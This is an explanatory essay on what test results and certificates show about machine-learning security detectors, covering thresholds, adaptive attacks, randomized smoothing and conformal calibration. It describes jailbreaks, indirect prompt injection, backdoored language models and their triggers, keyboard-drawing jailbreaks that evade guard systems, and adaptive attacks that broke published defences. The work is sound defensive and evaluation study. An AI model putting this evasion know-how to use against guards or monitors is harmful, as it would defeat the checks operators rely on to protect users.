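# What certification means for machine learning security detectors: guarantees and measured performance

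## Detectors, their errors and their attackers

A security detector is a program that scores an input or a model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion monitors have long worked this way, and many now learn their scoring rule from examples. Machine learning has also created new systems to guard, such as an image classifier that a few stickers can fool, a language model with a hidden behaviour planted in it, or a chatbot that follows instructions buried in a web page. Developers mostly offer test results as evidence that their detectors work. Some also offer a certificate, which is a proved statement about when the detector must raise an alarm or how rarely it raises a false one. To judge either kind of claim, a reader needs to know which errors a detector can make and who is trying to cause them.

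### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Write s(x) for the score of a case x, and t for the threshold. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) ≥ t. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm, and its true positive rate is the share of attacks on which it does so. The remaining attacks are missed. Take an invented detector whose scores run from 0 to 1, and let it score 1,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones:

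| Threshold t | False alarms (of 1,000) | False positive rate | Attacks caught (of 100) | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 200 | 20% | 98 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5% | 90 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 1% | 70 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1% | 35 | 65 |

Raising t can only remove alarms, so the true and false positive rates fall together. Moving the threshold therefore cannot improve both rates at once, though a better scoring rule could. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every t gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, ignoring ties.

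AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above legitimate prompts, but a detector that ranks well can still make bad decisions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes the two because a detector in use has to allow or block each prompt under a limit on false positives, and one that ranks acceptably may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compares several detectors of hostile prompts on one deliberately difficult mixture. The detector Jev ranked prompts better than both tested variants of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier, yet it missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5. The Prompt Guard variants missed more than 90% at their default thresholds. With thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, the methods caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks.

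Some detectors are general-purpose language models instructed to judge whether a prompt is hostile. For these, the wording of the instruction acts as the threshold, even if nobody sets a number. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one such judge with four wordings. Its true positive rate on injected prompts ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

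The threshold t must be chosen before new cases arrive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless cases it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better. Calibration means choosing t in advance, with a proved limit on false alarms. A threshold chosen informally can easily go wrong. The detector of tampered models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the largest score among a few held-out clean models as its threshold, and it flagged every tampered model in the study. But when the researchers trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the step size in training), two scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The change in training caused these false alarms without any attack, and correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both.

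An error rate describes a detector's performance on a particular set of cases. On the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), three widely known filters had false positive rates of 0.6% (PromptGuard), 2.2% (OpenAI Moderation) and 0.1% (Llama Guard 4). *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 guard systems from 17 developers, partly on harmless requests wrapped in forms that attackers use, such as role-play or encoded text. On those prompts, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models. Waibl and colleagues count alarms on these prompts as errors because they are measuring detection of harmful intent, but an operator who wants to block the wrapper itself would count them differently.

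### What detectors look for

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Detectors of adversarial examples inspect the input. The research tool A²D, from *Attack as Defense* (2021), attacks each input and scores it by how much effort the attack takes, on the premise that inputs an attacker has already altered are easier to attack.

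An **adversarial patch** is a change confined to one region of an image, though it may be plainly visible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes two physical examples, black and white stickers that defeat a road sign classifier and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Here too, the detector inspects the input. Commercial identity checks face a wider range of physical tricks. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

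A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and the **trigger** is the input pattern that activates it. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". A defender can inspect the model for the backdoor before use, or inspect inputs for the trigger during use.

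Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research on a model-inspecting scanner for open-weight models. The company claims a low false positive rate for it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and relies on memorised triggers appearing in the samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models, though so few clean models are weak evidence for a low false positive rate. How well the sampling step works also depends on the backdoor. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that step alone on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only one sample in 512 was related to the trigger.

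Detectors of **triggered inputs** work while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the example of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. In controlled experiments, such probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, and some did so without any training on the trigger.

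A difficulty specific to model inspection is that a clean model may contain something very like a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) summarises a multi-year US government programme that tested such detectors, and lists among its main results the prevalence of "natural" Trojans, patterns that act like triggers although nobody planted them.

**Malware** and **network intrusions** are the oldest targets of learned detectors. The detector inspects a program file, an email or a stream of traffic, usually to protect a computer or a network. In that case the detector is the only learned model, so an attacker who fools it has beaten the defence outright. Researchers have evaded two commercial examples, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. An altered program must still run and altered traffic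 must still be valid, a constraint that attackers don't face with images.

A **jailbreak** is a prompt with which a user tries to get past the limits on a language model's output. A **prompt injection** exploits the combining of trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. In the indirect form, a third party plants the hostile text in an email or web page that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Detectors for both inspect the input. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections at 0.3% false positives. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but these models were looking for harm, and their instructions did not mention injection. When jailbreaks were drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half.

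### Attackers who know about the detector

A rate such as PIGuard's 92.1% describes performance on a fixed set of attacks. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks that an optimisation procedure tunes against a particular target. The rate does not measure how the detector performs when somebody tunes an attack against it, and defining that question precisely requires a threat model.

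A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system including its training data, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit queries and see the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the attacker alters images at the time of use, has white-box knowledge, uses gradients or approximations to them, and keeps the L2 norm of the alteration below 1.5. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A claim made under this threat model does not extend to an alteration with an L2 norm of 1.6.

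An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker designs it only after the defender has settled every detail, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then repairs the detector, the attacker has to redesign the attack for the repaired version. The paper also recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it. Suppose one attack evades a detector on the odd-numbered images of a test set, and another evades it on the even-numbered ones. Each attack alone leaves a true positive rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image reduces it to zero.

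Defences have done poorly under this kind of testing. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen published defences whose own developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. They conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. This also undermines comparisons between detectors. For the same reason, *Attack as Defense* includes adaptive attacks on its own detector but not on the rival detectors in its comparison.

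*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". That seems right for claims about a determined attacker, but it is probably too harsh as a judgment of usefulness, because many real attackers make little effort. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing anything. A detector that stops only crude attacks can still be useful, but its test results don't support a claim about an attacker who has studied it.

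In ordinary prediction, such as forecasting rain, no opponent reacts to the forecast, so past data are fair evidence of how good future forecasts will be. Roughly the same is true of a detector's harmless cases. People write ordinary emails and programs without regard to its threshold t, so a sample of them can be used to estimate the false positive rate. An attacker, however, may look for whatever scores lowest. Let A(x) be the set of versions of an attack x that the threat model permits. If any version in A(x) scores below t, a fully informed attacker will use one that does. The true positive rate against that attacker is therefore the share of attacks for which every version in A(x) scores at least t, and a sample of last year's attacks may be of almost no use for estimating it.

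This contrast has exceptions. Harmless cases also drift without any attack, as the clean models with the slower learning rate did. Attackers can also deliberately raise the false positive rate. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker adds spam full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, until the filter flags so much legitimate mail that it becomes useless.

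### Always alarming and never alarming

If t is 0 in the table above, the detector alarms on everything, so it misses none of the 100 attacks but raises 1,000 false alarms. If t is above the highest possible score, the detector never alarms, so it raises no false alarms but misses all 100 attacks. Neither detector needs machine learning, and adaptive attacks can't affect either one because their output doesn't depend on the input. A detector that ignores its input and alarms at random 1% of the time meets a 1% limit on false positives, but catches only 1% of attacks. To rule out such detectors, a guarantee must limit both errors for the same detector at the same threshold.

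Some real products come close to always alarming or never alarming. Lakera Guard had the highest jailbreak detection rate in the tests by Waibl and colleagues, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. An alarm that sounded at random 81.9% of the time would have caught about the same share of the attacks. The Prompt Guard variants in *From Detection to Decision* came close to never alarming, missing more than nine attacks in ten at their default thresholds.

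## What a test shows and what a certificate shows

The detection rates of Lakera Guard and Prompt Guard come from tests on fixed collections of prompts. If a detector catches 92 attacks out of 100, the test shows that it catches those 92, and any belief about the next attack is an inference from the results. A certificate is instead a proof that the detector catches every attack meeting some condition C, or that an error rate is at most r with probability at least p.

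One missed attack lowers a test result by one case, but it would refute a certificate if the attack met condition C. No practical number of caught attacks can prove that the detector catches every attack meeting C, because C usually covers far more cases than anyone can try. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each number by one step or leave it unchanged, there are 3^3072 possible versions, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once, based on how the detector computes its score.

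Condition C is the threat model in mathematical form. It might be "any change with an L2 norm below 0.5" or "any change confined to a square covering 2% of the image".

### Bounds from above and from below

Let W be the worst-case true positive rate, which is the rate against a fully informed attacker who evades detection whenever any permitted version of a malicious sample scores below t. We usually cannot compute W, but testing gives an upper bound on it and proof gives a lower bound.

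Take 100 invented malicious images. A tester searches the permitted versions of each, and for 20 of the images finds a version that evades the detector. An attacker can certainly get those 20 through, so W is at most 80%. On the other 80 the search failed, which may be to the credit of the detector or the fault of the search. Somebody else then proves, for 55 of the images, that no permitted version evades detection. W is therefore at least 55%:

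certified rate (55%) ≤ W ≤ rate measured under attack (80%)

A developer who publishes only the 80% figure is reporting an upper bound, though readers tend to take it as an estimate. The remaining 25 images are undecided. A stronger attack might succeed on all of them, or the detector might hold on all of them and the method of proof might be too crude to show it. A better attack that succeeded on 20 more images would lower the upper bound to 60%, while a finer proof that covered 78 images would leave almost no gap between the upper and lower bounds.

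In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter distinguish exact methods of proof from conservative ones. An exact method determines for each input whether an evading version exists. When they wrote, nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an input that has no evading version.

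The two bounds are equal for the simplest detectors, such as linear ones. Suppose a detector computes s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and raises an alarm at 10 or above, and an attack scores 12. The attacker lowers the score fastest by moving directly against the weight vector (3, 4), which has length 5, so a change of L2 norm d lowers the score by at most 5d. No change smaller than (12 − 10)/5 = 0.4 can prevent the alarm, and a change of 0.41 in the worst direction does prevent it. In a neural network, the steepest direction varies with the input, so this calculation no longer works.

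### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by replacing the network's single answer with a vote. To classify an image x, the defender makes many copies and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy. The defender then runs the copies through the original classifier f and returns the most common answer. An attacker who alters x slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap and each answer's share of the vote can't change abruptly.

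Let pA be the probability that f gives the winning answer A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote still returns A after any alteration with an L2 norm smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker limited to a change of size R can change one pixel value by 163 steps, or 100 of them by 16 steps each.

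The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that answer A on 90% of the noisy copies of x, which is the one whose support for A falls fastest as the attacker shifts the image by a distance d. When there are only two possible answers, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its support for A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). With the numbers above, support falls from 90% to 68% at d = 0.4, 50% at d = 0.64 and 38% at d = 0.8. Since the worst classifier keeps its majority for A up to d = 0.64, the real one does too. Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the real classifier might be the worst one, but a particular network may keep its majority at much larger shifts.

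For a neural network, the defender can't calculate pA exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower confidence bound on pA. They then assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up. They set α = 0.001, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a radius within which the vote could change. These cautious estimates reduce the radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With only 100 copies, 90 of which vote for A, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius falls to 0.38.

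Sampling also gives a clear example of a loose proof. Imagine a classifier that answers A for every image whatsoever. No attack can change its vote, so its true radius is infinite. The defender, however, sees only n unanimous votes, from which the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues can certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Certified radius (σ = 0.5, α = 0.001) | True radius |
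|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | infinite |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | infinite |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | infinite |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | infinite |

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test images, which took 110 seconds each. With σ = 0.25, the vote was correct on 67% of images without an attack, and it was both correct and provably stable up to a norm of 0.5 on 49%. The best certified figure for a norm of 2.0 was 19%, and the noise needed to reach it lowered accuracy without an attack to 57%.

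The theorem applies to an ideal vote over unlimited copies. In use, the defender samples a limited number of copies and abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can exploit this by finding an alteration inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied, so the system repeatedly abstains. An operator who wants a security guarantee would probably have to treat each abstention as an alarm and accept the resulting false positives.

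Because the theorem holds for any function f, it also applies to a detector. If the two possible answers are "alarm" and "no alarm", R is a guarantee about the detector. When the detector raises the alarm on 90% of the noisy copies of an attack, no further alteration with a norm below 0.64 can silence it. If the answers are "cat" and "dog", the guarantee concerns the protected model and involves no alarm. The formula does not require answer A to be correct, so a missed attack can also have a certified radius. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) regard this as a serious weakness.

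### Four meanings of "certified"

The 0.1% in randomized smoothing is the chance that the random noise samples lead to a wrong certificate. Other claims called certification involve a different probability, or none.

| Meaning | What somebody has established | Source of any uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | Every case meeting C sets off the alarm | None, if the proof is correct |
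| Proof with high probability | The same, unless the procedure was unlucky | Random numbers that the defender draws |
| Statistical bound | The error rate is at most r, with stated confidence | Which cases happened to enter the sample |
| Institutional certification | A product meets a published requirement | Depends on the requirement |

The linear detector with its radius of 0.4 has a deterministic proof. Interval bound propagation gives the same kind of proof for some neural networks. It starts with the range of values each input could take under attack and calculates the range of possible values after each layer. If the lowest possible final score is at least t, no attack within those input ranges can prevent the alarm. Cullen and colleagues explain that the time and memory required grow with the model, so large models need approximations, and that developers also have to change how they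 train the network.

For a single case, a proof that holds with high probability is nearly as good as one that holds with certainty, because the attacker cannot control the defender's random numbers. But errors accumulate over many cases, and among 10,000 certificates issued at α = 0.001, up to ten could be wrong on average.

A statistical bound is calculated from a sample of cases. If a detector raises no alarms on 3,000 harmless files, its owner can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%, because a detector with a rate of 0.1% would raise no alarms on 3,000 such files only about 5% of the time. This assumes that future files come from the same source as the 3,000. Conformal calibration also gives bounds of this kind, under a similar assumption.

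In the institutional sense, certification means that a laboratory or regulator has examined a product and attests that it meets a requirement. The evidence may be a proof, test results or an inspection of the developer's paperwork, and a reader can't tell which from the word "certified" on the label.

Under ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance as conditions vary, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. Such an analysis ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which correspond to the 55, 20 and 25 images in the invented example. According to the standard, most of these guarantees are local, meaning they hold only around one tested sample. The certified rate of 55% therefore consists of 55 separate proofs. Expecting the same rate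 on next year's attacks is an ordinary statistical inference, which may fail if those attacks are different.

A companion text, 24029-3, covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC circulated it as a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) and still list it as under development. In one procedure, the assessor sets a critical probability in advance and estimates how often the network violates a robustness property. If the estimate is below that probability, the network counts as robust. This rule is sensible for accidental disturbances such as bad lighting but poor for security. A detector that fails on one permitted version in a million would pass with a critical probability of one in 100,000, but an attacker needs only that one version. According to the draft, statistical methods aren't sound, meaning that a pass doesn't guarantee the property, although they can search widely and find counterexamples.

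The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three classes of defence that have proven resilient: adversarial training (training the model on attacks), randomized smoothing and formal verification. According to the taxonomy, smoothing typically certifies only some of the test samples, and formal verification is resource-intensive, scales poorly and supports only certain mathematical operations. Even in avionics and cryptography, where formal methods are well established, engineers use them mainly when regulations require it.

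### The record of broken detectors

The case for accepting that drawback rests largely on the record of defences that tested well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using three kinds of attacker: a white-box attacker, a gray-box attacker who knew how the detector had been trained but couldn't access the trained version, and one who didn't know the detector existed.

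Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten detectors shows how far an upper bound can fall. Gong and colleagues trained a second neural network to separate altered images from natural ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the alterations made by an attacker unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an extra category, "altered", which the function outputs whenever the detector would flag the image. An ordinary attack that pushes this function towards a chosen digit has to fool both networks at once, and it succeeded every time. The average L2 norm of the alterations rose only slightly, from 2.05 without the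 detector to 2.31 with it. The detector was the same in both tests, so the fall from 98% to zero shows how weak the first attack was.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the obvious way to set up an attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An evaluator who knows all about the detector and attacks it in good faith can therefore still publish a result that overstates its strength. The draft 24029-3 allows this, because the methods it suggests for measuring adversarial robustness include the fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack. Two of the ten detectors, including Gong's, caught nearly all the alterations made with that method but failed completely against the informed attacker.

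The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported rates near zero.

These studies are not a random sample of all defences, and researchers have some incentive to pick ones they expect to break. Even so, the results support the low opinion of non-adaptive tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that an empirical defence is usually a best response to particular attacks, and the attacker needs only one route that the defender overlooked, whereas a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks.

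### Attacks that no theorem covers

Defenders of testing can make the same complaint about certificates, because the overlooked attack may lie outside the certified family of changes. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixel values by 100 steps each has an L2 norm of about 12.4. The largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues give ImageNet results is 3.0, and at that radius they could certify only 12% of images. Cullen and colleagues concede that rotating or shifting an image also tends to fall outside such limits. A separate proof may cover rotations (24029-2 gives the example of turning a picture of a car by up to five degrees), but someone has to think of each such family and define it.

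This is harder still with language. In NIST's example of a jailbreak, a drawing made of keyboard characters replaces the forbidden word. The two prompts mean the same thing, but the drawing puts many symbols in place of one word, so a theorem about attackers who swap up to five words for other words would not apply. No one has a formula for "all prompts with this meaning", and without a formula for C there is no theorem to prove. A human tester can try the drawing, a translation or a role-play without a formula.

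Testing can also conclusively rule out some guarantees. If a tester finds a version that evades the detector, no correct proof can cover a region containing that version. NIST therefore recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and judge it by how well it withstands unforeseen attacks. It adds that many evaluations are weak because this work is difficult and slow.

This reply is right that testing can cover more kinds of attack. For prompts, adaptive testing is often the only evidence of how a detector performs against a determined attacker. But testing more kinds of attack still gives only an upper bound on robustness, not a lower one. How much a detection rate under adaptive attack shows depends on the attackers' skill and effort, so a developer who publishes the rate without describing the attack tells the reader very little.

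### A careful empirical claim

Researchers can state the limits of a good empirical claim precisely. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images. The detector runs the input once through an open-weight model and records the model's internal activations at the last position of the input. At each layer, it finds the most similar examples among about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 hostile stored ones, and computes the share that are hostile. The score is the average of these shares over a range of layers.

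Azov and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate validation set, with more than 15,000 harmless examples and 5,000 hostile ones. They minimised missed attacks subject to a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, then froze every setting and measured the results on about 1,000 harmless and 1,550 hostile test cases. They did this for three small models:

| Underlying model | False positives, text | False positives, images | Missed text attacks (jailbreaks / injections) | Missed image attacks (jailbreaks / injections) |
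|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 11% | 39% / 32% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 6% | 0% | 20% / 25% | 24% / 32% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 0% | 30% / 76% | 100% / 59% |

The nominal false-alarm rate was 0.1% throughout, but the realised rate reached 110 times that. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since a true rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm among 1,000 harmless cases. With Phi-3.5, the detector also missed more than 30% of text attacks in the test, up from 3% in validation. Azov and colleagues call the 0.1% a criterion for choosing settings, not a guaranteed operating point, and warn that realised rates may differ when the inputs change.

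Azov and colleagues also support the claim carefully. They kept the test cases out of all tuning, reported false positives separately for text and images, and gave confidence bounds for rates measured as zero. With Phi-3.5, the detector caught all 646 image attacks, which puts the miss rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. This statistical bound applies to further attacks from the same collections, but not to an attacker who studies the stored examples and searches for an image whose activations resemble those of the harmless ones.

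Breaking the results down by source exposed a failure that an average would have hidden. With Gemma-3, the detector missed 1% of the image injections from the VPI-Bench collection but all 140 from the Astra collection. Averaging the activations over the whole input, instead of reading only the last position, cut the Astra misses to 24%, but the same change raised the false positive rate on text above 80%.

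## How conformal calibration bounds false alarms

Azov and colleagues chose their threshold so that at most 0.1% of harmless validation cases raised an alarm, but this gave no guarantee for new cases. Conformal calibration also sets the threshold from the scores of harmless cases, but it counts them slightly differently, which makes it possible to prove that the false positive rate is, on average, no higher than the nominal rate. The method assumes nothing about how the detector computes its scores or how those scores are distributed. Statisticians and computer scientists developed it from the late 1990s onwards, mainly to put error rates on predictions.

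### From scores to p-values

The operator needs a trained detector with score s(x) and a calibration set of n harmless cases that played no part in the training. The detector scores all n of them. When a new case x arrives, the operator computes its conformal p-value,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x)) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α, where α is the nominal false positive rate. The p-value is the new case's place in the ranking, counted from the top and divided by the number of cases. The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. Suppose the calibration scores are 0.12, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.58. A new case that scores 0.40 comes second out of five, so p = 0.4. One that scores 0.90 comes first, so p = 0.2. (Some papers treat low scores as suspicious and count the calibration scores at or below the new one, which comes to the same thing.)

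With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the operator raises an alarm when the p-value's numerator is at most 5, meaning that at most four calibration scores are at least as large as the new one. This happens exactly when the new score exceeds the fifth-largest calibration score, so the operator can compare each score with that threshold instead of computing a p-value. In general, the threshold is the kth-largest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Vovk (2012) proposes this rule for spam filters in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, with legitimate messages as the calibration set.

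### The ranking argument

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new harmless case wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though each card depends on the ones dealt before it.

We can rank the score of a new harmless case among the n calibration scores, from highest to lowest, assuming for now that no two are equal. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top k, which happens with probability k/(n + 1). Because k is α(n + 1) rounded down, this probability is at most α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, it is exactly 5/100.

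Ties only make the rule more cautious. Breaking them at random would give every case its own rank. The p-value instead counts all tied calibration scores as ranking above the new case, so it can place the new case lower than that rank but never higher. An alarm therefore still requires a rank in the top k. A detector with coarse scores can lose many alarms this way. If ten of the 99 calibration cases share the highest possible score, every new case has a p-value of at least 0.11, so at α = 0.05 the detector never alarms.

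Leaving out the 1 breaks the bound. If an operator picks a threshold that exactly five of 100 harmless cases exceed, the measured false alarm rate is 5%, but a new harmless case sets off the alarm whenever it ranks in the top six of the 101 cases that now include it, which has a probability of 5.9%.

The calibration cases must also be new to the detector. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values in generative design, requires the score to be trained independently of the calibration data. A detector that has learned from certain harmless files will usually score them as more normal than fresh ones. If those files were used for calibration, fresh harmless files would rank near the top too often. Exchangeability also fails if harmless traffic changes after calibration, which is common in practice.

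### The rate of the threshold in use

The 5% in the example is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But the operator draws the calibration set once and may keep the resulting threshold for months. If the 99 harmless cases happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold, which is the fifth-largest of those scores, will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms until someone recalibrates it.

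The size of this effect does not depend on the detector, as long as its scores have a continuous distribution. For a randomly drawn harmless case, the share of all harmless cases that would score higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised false positive rate is this share for the case with the fifth-largest calibration score, so it is the fifth-smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers. It therefore follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. In general, when the threshold is the kth-largest of n calibration scores, the rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) recount in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

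The realised false alarm rate exceeds a value E only if fewer than five calibration cases fall in the top share E of harmless cases, so the probabilities are easy to calculate. The rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5%, a 9% chance of exceeding 8%, and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 10%. One in 40 operators who follow the procedure correctly will therefore have at least twice the nominal rate.

The ranking argument gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and new cases. A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the one threshold actually in use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, that threshold's false alarm rate is at most α. Bates and colleagues illustrate the difference with many researchers who each collect their own data. A marginal guarantee bounds the researchers' average false alarm rate, while a calibration-conditional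 one bounds the individual rate for at least a share 1 − δ of them.

The guarantee a user needs depends on how many decisions rely on one threshold. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) calibrate warning systems for cars and robots. They argue that a marginal guarantee can satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one dangerous situation, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose failures may be correlated. A security team that filters a million files a day through one threshold is surely more like the fleet company than the driver.

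Vovk measured how much the error rate varies on real mail. He randomly divided the 4,601 messages of the Spambase collection into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this eight times. When he calibrated legitimate mail against legitimate mail only, at a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual error rate on legitimate test mail ranged from 3.7% to 6.9% and averaged 5.1%. Each calibration set and each test set held roughly 600 legitimate messages, so chance variation in each contributes a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. The observed range is about what the theory predicts.

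More calibration data narrow the spread of the realised false alarm rate. At a nominal rate of 5%, the standard deviation falls from 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration cases to 0.7 with 999. Low rates need more data, because the spread relative to the nominal rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the nominal rate. Bates and colleagues point out that a threshold set for 1% may have a realised rate above 1.5% even with 1,600 calibration cases. The chance of that is about one in thirty.

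Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different cases dependent, since a set of unusually ordinary cases makes every new harmless case look more suspicious. The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect adds up when an operator combines many of them. Fisher's method, which combines a batch's p-values into a single test of whether the batch contains anything abnormal, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large batches with three new cases per calibration case, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an average rate of 20.5%, and a rate above 71% for the worst tenth of calibration sets.

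Both kinds of guarantee limit only the average false alarm rate across all types of harmless cases. If a tenth of a firm's legitimate mail is in a language that the filter scores as unusual, a 5% limit allows the filter to flag half of that mail and none of the rest. Vovk suggests calibrating each category separately, with at least about 100 cases in a typical category.

### What the stronger guarantee costs

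An operator can obtain a calibration-conditional guarantee from the same data by choosing a higher threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the options are:

| Alarm when the score exceeds the | Average false positive rate | Chance that the realised rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| largest calibration score | 1% | 0.6% |
| second-largest | 2% | 4% |
| third-largest | 3% | 12% |
| fourth-largest | 4% | 26% |
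| fifth-largest | 5% | 44% |

For 95% confidence, the operator has to set the threshold at the second-largest calibration score instead of the fifth-largest. This lowers the average false positive rate to 2%, below the permitted 5%, but the detector then misses every attack that scores between the two. With 999 calibration cases, the detection loss is much smaller because the threshold only has to move from the 50th-largest score to the 39th-largest.

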